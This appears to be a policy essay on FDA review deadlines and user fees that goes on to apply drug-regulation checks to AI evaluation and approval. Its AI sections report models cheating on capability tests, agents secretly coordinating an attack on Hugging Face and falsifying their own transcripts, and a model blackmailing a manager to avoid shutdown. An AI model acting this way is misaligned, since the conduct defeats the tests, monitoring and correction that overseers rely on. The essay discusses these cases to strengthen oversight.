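The median approval times of 12 and eight months are exactly the deadlines, which suggests that FDA makes a large share of its decisions just before they are due. A rushed reviewer might let a problem through. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a later boxed warning were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 because companies withdraw few drugs.

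FDA staff, led by the economist Clark Nardinelli, wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that FDA's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter's team corrected the data, reran the analysis and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. The original ratios still circulate, but the corrected analysis supersedes them. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer study that again linked approvals near the deadline with more withdrawals and warnings.

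A separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017), found better support. They followed all 222 new drugs that FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and counted 71 (32%) that later had at least one serious safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice from FDA. Drugs approved within 60 days of FDA's review deadline had 1.9 times as many of these events as other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

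However, the study also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. Reviewers probably finish the easy cases early and argue over the difficult ones until the last week. If haste were the whole explanation, the drugs reviewed fastest should have had the most safety events.

A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose FDA approves 70 straightforward drugs, 20% of which will later need a serious warning, and 30 difficult ones, 45% of which will. It approves 50 straightforward and five difficult drugs early, and 20 straightforward and 25 difficult drugs near the deadline. About 22% of the early approvals and about 34% of the late ones then need a serious warning, a ratio of 1.5, even though no review was rushed. Downing's team adjusted for some differences between drugs, such as the illness and the type of approval,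 but no database records how hard the reviewers found a decision.

Studies disagree on whether drugs reviewed faster have more reported safety problems. In 2008 the economist Mary Olson found that drugs with shorter reviews later drew more reports of serious side effects, but Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such link the same year. Both studies relied on voluntary reports, which are a poor measure of how often a drug does harm.

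Deadlines probably do some harm, though probably less than the 2008 figures suggested. They would do this harm whoever paid the reviewers. Fees may even reduce it, since they pay for more people to do the work before the deadline.

### Whether the payer matters

The effect of company funding itself is harder to test, because every American drug review since 1992 has had both company funding and a deadline. *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that the fees expose the FDA to corporate capture without protecting it from politicians, and that this pressure has led to approvals without good evidence that the drugs work.

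The comparison with Europe counts against the idea that dependence on company fees is the main cause of lenient approvals. EMA gets a larger share of its money from companies than FDA does, so if fees were the main cause, EMA should have been the more lenient agency. Yet it refused eteplirsen in 2018, and its committee recommended refusing aducanumab in December 2021, after which Biogen withdrew the application. FDA had approved both drugs, and eteplirsen's maker did not owe it an application fee because the drug was for a rare disease. Two cases can't show that fees are harmless, though, and the two agencies work under different laws.

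The cases are consistent with companies gaining influence through close contact with the regulator. FDA met Biogen dozens of times about aducanumab, and companies ask for and get frequent meetings in the commitment letters. A regulator funded by taxes could hold as many meetings, but its budget would not depend on agreeing with the industry how many to hold.

### The eighth renewal

FDA opened talks on the eighth version of the law, covering fiscal years 2028 to 2032, with a public meeting in July 2025. The negotiations with companies took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had separate consultations. The seventh, in May 2026, lasted half an hour and confirmed that the negotiations were over.

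FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and January 9, 2026, and three meetings with everyone else. These counts exaggerate the difference a little, because FDA and the companies split into groups on subjects such as finance and manufacturing, and several groups often met on the same day. Patient groups had told FDA the previous summer that they felt shut out, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Industry and consumer groups call for improved review practices*.

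FDA published the proposed commitment letter in August 2026. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that the review deadlines stay the same. The main additions, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) sets them out, are these:

- FDA would give priority to questions about the protocols of pivotal trials that are about to start.
- Companies could meet FDA about their factories before they apply, and again if an inspection finds problems. FDA could then extend the deadline once, by three months.
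- An outside contractor would study why so many applications fail in the first round.
- The application fee would fall by half if the application includes a phase 1 trial in the United States that began after October 1, 2027. This change needs legislation.

The letter also refers to "high attrition" of FDA staff under the current programme, and in response FDA would reserve part of the fees for hiring and keeping reviewers (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026, *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters*).

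According to FDA's minutes of an April consultation (FDA, 2026), some patient and consumer groups liked the fee agreement's plans for rare diseases and for factories. Several worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety, and that FDA had too few people to keep its new promises. They also objected that the agreement had no way to measure whether the fees produced safer drugs or better health. Participants complained that independent researchers could not attend the regular meetings FDA planned to hold with companies about Sentinel, its system for searching health records.

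This last complaint seems the strongest, because Sentinel deals with drugs already on sale. A company may have good reason to discuss an unapproved drug with FDA in private, but that reason is much weaker once millions of people are taking the drug.

In May, the groups asked whether FDA would publish, along with the letter, the changes it wanted Congress to make to the law. FDA (2026), which had not published such changes before, said it would consider doing so. The agenda for the September 16 public meeting, in FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026), listed trade association officials presenting the proposals alongside FDA officials. Another 22 speakers then shared 75 minutes.

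Public comments closed on October 16. FDA has to review them, revise the letter if it wants to, and send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The members elected in November 2026 will vote on the recommendations less than nine months before the fees expire.

### What could replace the present system

Several of the people in charge of the renewal had wanted something different. A commission led by Kennedy, now the health secretary, proposed abolishing the fees. Marty Makary, when he was commissioner, asked for lower fees to help small companies (BioSpace's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Proposes Lowering Industry User Fees*). His deputy Grace Graham wanted to keep the fees but change the process, so that FDA and the industry would seem less close (Citeline's *US FDA Legislative Lead Calls For User Fee Reforms*). The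 negotiated system looks much like the old one. The law professor Daniel Aaron and the lawyer Grant Boyden have since set out a range of ways to reform or abolish the fees in a white paper drawing on a June 2026 workshop at Boston University, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Aaron & Boyden on Reimagining FDA’s Corporate Funding* (2026).

Abolishing the fees without replacing them would be the worst option. The drugs programme would lose three-quarters of its money, and the experts Roll Call interviewed thought this would gut the agency. If the deadlines stayed, the programme would have to meet them with a quarter of its budget, and any harm from rushing would get worse. If the deadlines were abolished too, patients could expect waits similar to those of 1992.

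Replacing the fees with general taxation would cost about $1.9 billion a year, or less than $6 for each American. BioCentury's *The case for scrapping user fees* (2025) favours this in principle, but concedes that fees are more predictable than a "fickle Congress". The main drawback is that Congress would have to quadruple its spending on the drugs programme and renew it every year, when the latest budget request would cut that spending. FDA can keep reviewing drugs during a government shutdown with fees it has already collected, but a tax-funded agency would have no such reserve. Companies would also still lobby Congress, which would then control all of FDA's money.

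The industry could instead fund FDA through a levy unlinked to applications. Yearly product fees already supply four-fifths of the fee revenue, so FDA could drop the application fee and raise the yearly fee by a quarter, to about $521,000. This would help small companies, which often have no product on sale when they first apply, but it would also remove a deterrent to submitting weak applications. It would do little to reduce the industry's influence unless Congress also set the levy permanently by formula, as other taxes are set, and stopped asking FDA to negotiate its commitments with the companies that pay. With those changes, companies would have less reason to support the fees, and FDA would lose their help in getting its budget through Congress.

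Giving the public seats at the negotiation is the easiest change. A group at Yale recommends keeping the fees and widening participation, according to RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming not gutting PDUFA*. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, wants patient advocates and researchers without industry ties included in the talks, and argues that speed should come second to safety and effectiveness. Finding such people takes care, because the research on advisory committees found that most patient groups accept money from drug companies. More parties would also slow the talks, and companies might offer less money if they had to share control over how FDA spends it. Still, FDA could open its Sentinel meetings and publish the proposed legal text without waiting for Congress.

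Of these reforms, the levy with a permanent formula would do most to end the bargaining, and public seats would be the easiest to get by September 2027. Neither would deal with decisions that pile up at the deadline. The new letter offers a three-month extension for factory problems, and FDA could let reviewers also use it when a safety question remains open in the final weeks. Some patients would then wait up to three months longer for a drug that turned out to be fine.

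## Applying these checks to AI developers' capability evidence

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These *developers* choose the tests, run them and write up the results, much as a sponsor does with its trials. But no US agency has to read the evidence before a model goes on sale.

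### How developers test for dangerous abilities

Most large developers have a written policy that sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each danger it tracks. Staff run *capability evaluations* to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. They may ask the model exam questions about laboratory methods, or put it on an isolated computer and have it attack software. Occasionally they run something close to a drug trial, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet.

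A model's score depends on how much effort testers put into *elicitation*, or bringing out its abilities. They can reword the instructions, supply better tools, allow more attempts, or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. In 2024, Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described this work at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, and many other researchers worried that lawmakers were relying on safety tests that did not yet exist.

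The developer publishes its results in a *system card*, a long document that usually comes out with the model and gives the company's own judgement on the thresholds. Some cards include a summary by an outside tester. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had remote access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR took no payment and cautioned that it had not checked whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds.

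### Finding nothing favours the developer

A drug company has to show that its drug works, so a small or careless trial usually hurts the company that ran it. An AI developer that wants its model to stay below a capability threshold has the opposite incentive, because a weak test is more likely to miss a capability. The closest drug case is a safety trial too small to reveal a harm.

If a model tries 20 times to break into a test network and fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. At that rate, a criminal who used the model for ten attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

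That calculation assumes that the testers tried as hard as the criminal would. If they gave the model too little time or the wrong tools, repeating the test 200 times would not help, just as a safety trial at a tenth of the normal dose would mislead no matter how many patients it enrolled. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns about developers testing models only with their safeguards on. These tests make a model look less dangerous than it will be once users find a way around the safeguards.

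After the rosiglitazone dispute, FDA required makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart risk. An AI developer could likewise have to show that its model's ability is below a stated level, instead of reporting that it found no sign of danger. It would also have to show that the test could have detected the ability, for instance by giving the same tasks to human experts or to a model already known to be capable. If the experts also fail, the model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

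Some incentives instead favour overstating how capable or dangerous models are. Developers advertise how well their models write software, and much the same skill counts towards thresholds for hacking and for automating AI research. Outsiders can therefore compare the sales claims with the safety claims. Researchers who study misbehaviour may also gain attention from alarming results. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute said that many tests of whether models secretly work against their users "lack hypotheses and control conditions", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's model threatened to reveal a fictional manager's affair to avoid being shut down. Most news coverage did not explain that the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to produce blackmail.

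Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that AI companies are ready for auditors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that they make no standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. "The risk is low" is much harder to check than a drug company's claim that its drug beats prednisone at week 52. This is a serious obstacle, but requiring evidence can push companies to make claims precise enough to test. Drug regulation began with a similar obstacle. Congress required well-controlled studies in 1962, but FDA didn't issue detailed rules on what that meant until 1970.

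The six checks need different things before they can work on AI.

| Check | What it would mean for a developer | What it needs first | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance plans | Fix the tasks, scoring rules and passing score before testing | A fixed version of the model | Yes |
| Complete reporting | List every test of every version | A log that outsiders can see | In part |
| Inspection | Let outsiders examine models, records and staff | A legal right of access | In part |
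| Reanalysis | Let outsiders score the raw records again | Complete records that nobody has altered | In part |
| Incident reports | Report harms and near misses | A legal duty and stored logs | In part |
| Discovery | Hand over internal documents in a lawsuit | Someone with grounds to sue | Mostly fails |

### Advance plans: one model, three scores

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

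METR (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated such attempts.

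| How METR treats an attempt with cheating | Time horizon | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they count cheating differently. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (three of five) if the testers drop those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Day-long tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. The longer estimates are also mostly extrapolation, because they are far longer than the tasks in the test.

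People defend each of the three ways to score an attempt in which the model cheated, but each has a drawback. Counting the attempt as a failure is fair if the question is whether the model can do the work, but it understates the model's skill if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success overstates the model's skill at the intended work, although finding hidden answers is a skill useful to a hacker. Dropping these attempts removes many of the hardest and most informative tasks.

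Statisticians in drug trials face similar choices about patients who drop out. Counting them as failures is usually cautious because it makes the drug look worse. But in a test of a dangerous ability, counting cheating as failure makes the model look safer. If a policy required extra safeguards at 40 hours, a developer that chose its scoring rule after seeing these results could count cheating as failure and release the model without the safeguards.

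METR already had a usual rule, published all three figures, and said that none was a robust measurement. Its conclusion that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A developer running the same test could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully said it had followed the standard method.

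Developers should therefore fix a plan in advance that defines what counts as cheating, how to score it, and who will identify it without knowing how each decision affects the total. The plan should also define when cheating makes a test inconclusive. For example, if a model cheats in more than one in ten attempts, the plan could require the developer to close the loopholes and repeat the test before claiming that the model is below the threshold.

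If developers post their tasks on a public registry, the tasks could end up in the next model's training data. Developers could instead leave a dated copy with an outside evaluator or publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. A hash of the model would show whether the developer released the version it had tested. But users can give a released model new tools, so a developer has to repeat its tests as the tools improve.

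Tests also become outdated faster than medical outcomes do. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Computers cannot mark such work, so a plan has to name the judges in advance and ensure that they do not know whose work they are marking.

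With those adjustments, advance planning carries over well to AI developers. A developer can write and deposit a plan without any new law, and doing so costs far less than the testing.

### Complete reporting: the versions that nobody sees

The clearest evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

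The researchers simulated the effect and found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Under the usual formula for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of votes against its rival. They then entered several versions on the real site and found that a company could gain even by entering identical versions, because one would score higher by chance. The site's operators disputed the paper's account and said it wasn't unfair that some companies chose to submit more versions than others.

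A developer may publish only its highest score to top a leaderboard, or only its lowest to stay below a capability threshold. Either way, readers need to know how many tests the developer ran. FDA's files gave Erick Turner's team that information about antidepressant trials.

Including unreleased models can also change an estimate. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as they used to. METR used Anthropic's own index of test scores and got 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, because it included newer models that the company had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The two estimates are compatible, and a system card for one model need not cover the others. But Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, so the models it uses internally matter even if nobody can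 buy them. Cotra says in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on her reading of METR's report, the company has already crossed that threshold. The US government closed a similar gap for drugs in 2016, when it extended the duty to report trial results to products that the FDA had never approved.

Reporting standards help readers judge the tests that developers publish. The STREAM standard addresses system cards in which developers claim a model is better than the average human without saying which humans, or give no human comparison. But a standard can't reveal a missing test, and voluntary standards are easy to ignore, as medical journals have done with CONSORT.

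Reporting every test partly carries over to AI developers. A developer could list all the tests it ran. If detailed results would help someone build a weapon, it could give them to an evaluator and publish only summaries. But someone with access to the company has to check the list against its computer logs.

### Inspection: evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators' access to AI developers has grown quickly. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, an internal critique of that report, and interviews with staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief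 executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports.

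Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The table compares two of these arrangements with an FDA inspection. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

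| | FDA at a trial site | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | The company's agreement | The company's agreement |
| Who goes in | Inspectors whom FDA chooses | Six METR staff with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| What they see | Patient charts and trial records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
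| Limits on access | No right to financial records, prices or most sales data | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Whatever OpenAI thinks the assessment needs |
| Limits on publishing | FDA blacks out much of its inspection documents | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

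Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic can in one respect see more than an FDA inspector at a hospital, because they may be able to read the kind of internal files that would have revealed ChemoCentryx's first analysis of the avacopan trial. But a drug company can't choose its inspector or end an awkward inspection, and FDA can refuse to approve the drug if the data are unreliable. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that access for groups like METR depends on company policy and falls far short of the independence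 expected of bank examiners. METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, and told readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

Another difference is how evaluators are funded. METR took no payment for its Opus 5.5 test, but Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has called for a ban on such commercial ties. FDA also depends on company fees, but a drug company unhappy with FDA can't take its fee to another agency.

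Inspection therefore carries over in part. The companies have shown that outsiders can work inside them without stopping the research. Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord have promised outside auditors, but evaluators still have no legal right to enter and no way to stay if a company wants them to leave.

### Reanalysis: reading the agents' records

Anyone who rescores a model's test needs its *transcripts*, the records of what it wrote and did at each step. They often include the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Transcripts are in some ways better than hospital charts, because a computer makes them automatically and an outsider can search thousands at once. But an investigation in August 2026 showed how transcripts can go wrong.

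In July, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was apparently part of an effort to learn how the test would score them.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. To check what was still missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at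 random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, though the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps. An FDA inspector makes a similar check when comparing a sponsor's database with hospital charts.

These agents had altered some of their own records, which a drug cannot do. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

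The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, to find the important passages. The report, which was also published by Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, notes that these copies often accepted the attacking agents' point of view and could have lied without anyone noticing. Having another company's model read the transcripts as well would have been a useful check.

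OpenAI chose which dates to investigate, agreed to seven questions, and ruled out others, including whether its safeguards had worked. It could also remove confidential information. The investigators acknowledged that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. FDA reviewers may also feel pressure from companies, but they don't depend on an invitation to see the next application.

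Outsiders can also check a developer's argument without redoing its tests. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey the company cited provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When FDA reviewers reach a conclusion like that, an official has to act on it or overrule them, but METR can only publish its disagreement.

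Readers may also be unable to judge who is right. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would help competitors speed up too, increasing the risk that worried METR.

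Drug companies can't make that argument, because a rival that learns from a trial doesn't endanger the public. The argument is a good reason to keep the details off the internet, but a weaker reason to show them to only one outside team. METR says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and the two teams that reanalysed Medtronic's bone-growth data showed how differently experts can read the same records. Anthropic could show a second group the same material under the same confidentiality rules.

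### Incident reports

California now gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, the same deadline drug companies have for reporting a serious new side effect to FDA. Developers can calculate how often something goes wrong more easily than doctors can, because their logs record both how many times a model ran and how many times it misbehaved. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. The logs don't cover models that people download and run on their own computers.

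A report is only useful if someone investigates the cause. The Decoder describes METR's proposal for such investigations. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were running, and whether the model had tried to deceive people. They would then ask whether a particular part of the training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Its work at OpenAI covered most of the first step and none of the second.

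Developers should report near misses too. OpenAI said in August that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. If OpenAI had been required to report this, outsiders might have asked questions earlier.

Incident reporting carries over only partly, because it depends on learning from early cases. The FDA can restrict a drug after a few patients develop liver failure, which protects most of the people who would have taken it. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the first report may come too late to prevent most of the harm.

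### Discovery

Lawsuits have begun to challenge AI developers' safety testing. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had squeezed months of planned safety testing for its model GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Newspapers had already reported the hurried testing in 2024, so the allegation did not come from discovery. Megan Garcia brought a similar suit against the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test the evidence in public.

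Testimony about safety checks has also emerged from Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In a deposition played at the 2026 trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board. Courts can also order developers to hand over raw records. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, judges made OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

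Legal discovery mostly fails as a check on dangerous abilities, because the harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent have not happened yet. Nobody can sue over the risk that a model will help build a weapon. Families' lawsuits will mainly uncover documents about how chatbots treat vulnerable users.

Shareholders could get the other documents sooner because, as in the avacopan case, they can sue without showing that a product injured anyone. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public for the first time, according to Newsroom America. If the company wrongly told investors that a model was below a threshold and its share price then fell, shareholders' lawyers could ask for the test results.

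## Whether AI models should need approval as drugs do

Outside evaluators can publish their disagreement with an AI developer, but they can't stop it from releasing a model. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, which gives companies a strong reason to hand over their data and let inspectors in. Several members of Congress now want a federal agency to have similar power over AI models.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term *approval regulation* for a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Governments can also require tests without the power to stop a sale, as a 2023 US executive order did when it made developers report certain results. Requiring both tests and approval changes what a company does long before the regulator decides. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than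 the company would settle for, so the company tests more. A company that will need approval for its next product also has a reason not to deceive the regulator about the current one. That reason should be at least as strong for AI developers, which release new models several times a year.

### Where models differ from drugs

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell think that simply copying the FDA would be a poor way to regulate AI. Carpenter led the research on drugs approved near the FDA's deadlines.

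One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer can train an AI model further after testing, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards, and other companies can build on it. The law can solve part of this. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drugs are easy to identify partly because Congress and FDA defined what counts as a new one. A U.S. House bill introduced in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), attempts the same for AI. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later training, and defines a "substantial modification" as a change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. One example is releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once the weights are public, anyone can alter the model without permission, and regulators can't enforce later rules on every copy.

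Another difficulty is that nobody can put a probability on the worst harms. The FDA's reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they can count the cases in a trial. AI evaluators have no such count for a model helping someone start a pandemic. This is a serious problem for rules that weigh benefits against risks, as the July bill does. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, and the disaster it might cause would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of disaster is below 2%. An evaluator who thinks the chance is 0.1% would pass the model, one who thinks it is 5% would reject it, and no test could show which of them is right. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by asking whether the model can carry out a specified dangerous task, and whether its safeguards hold when experts attack them. Tests can answer those questions, though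 someone still has to decide which tasks are too dangerous.

A drug mostly injures the people who take it, but a model can also hurt people who never used it. A thief who steals one copy of a model can make thousands more. A decision just before sale would come too late for some of these dangers. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test inside OpenAI. Drug law also has an earlier check, which gives FDA 30 days to object before a sponsor first tests a drug in people. An AI regulator would need a similar check before a developer trains a powerful model or uses it internally.

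The FDA also gets help that an AI regulator would lack. Insurers seldom pay for unapproved drugs, and hospitals know about the trials they host, so a company can't easily test or sell a drug in secret. An AI company could run a model in its own data centre without anyone outside noticing.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They want governments to experiment with other kinds of AI rules and improve the tests, and they note that approval can work alongside liability and other kinds of regulation. Drug law also developed in steps, but each step followed a disaster. That would be a poor way to develop AI rules, because the first AI disaster could be a pandemic.

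### Approval before training

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, is more optimistic and works out how a full system would run. He borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power asks for permission. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects the model to gain and its security.
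2. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer proposes an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place.

The second step is the most valuable because it sets the passing standard before anyone knows the results, much as a special protocol assessment does for a drug trial. Salvador argues for copying aviation because of its safety record. Only two people died on American commercial flights between 2010 and the time he wrote, though a collision over Washington killed 67 the following January. But aviation regulators wrote their requirements after decades of studying crashes, and Salvador acknowledges that nobody has yet written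 a comprehensive list of requirements for AI or designed reliable experiments to test each one. He also worries that developers would use unapproved models internally, and that computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also drew lessons from the FDA. It argued that approval is useful largely because it forces companies to produce information that nobody else could get. The reboxetine case supports this, since Germany's institute could not force Pfizer to hand over its data and got it only by complaining in public. AI Now also wanted regulators to ask whether AI products are effective as well as safe. That question suits a product with a stated purpose, such as software that reads X-rays, but a general model has no single claim to test.

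### Delay and the advantage of size

Critics say that approval would delay useful products and protect the largest companies, which can best afford the paperwork. The slow drug reviews before companies paid user fees support the first complaint. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of approval comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision.

Those experiments are much quicker for AI. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in ten business days, while a phase 3 trial takes one to four years. Delay also does less harm, because customers can keep using the previous model, whereas a patient may have no other treatment. The main exception is a model that finds security flaws. People defending hospitals and banks would have to wait for it, while attackers might already have a foreign model of similar skill.

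Whether approval favours large companies depends on whom it covers. The July bill requires outside assessments only of developers that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Start-ups would be exempt, so the burden would fall on the companies that critics expect to benefit. The bill's more serious flaw is that officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build a model with the same dangerous abilities, so more such models could fall outside the law.

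Approval therefore seems justified for the few largest developers and for dangers that tests can detect, such as a model's ability to hack or to help make biological weapons. No current test is enough to certify that a model is safe in general.

### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary accord

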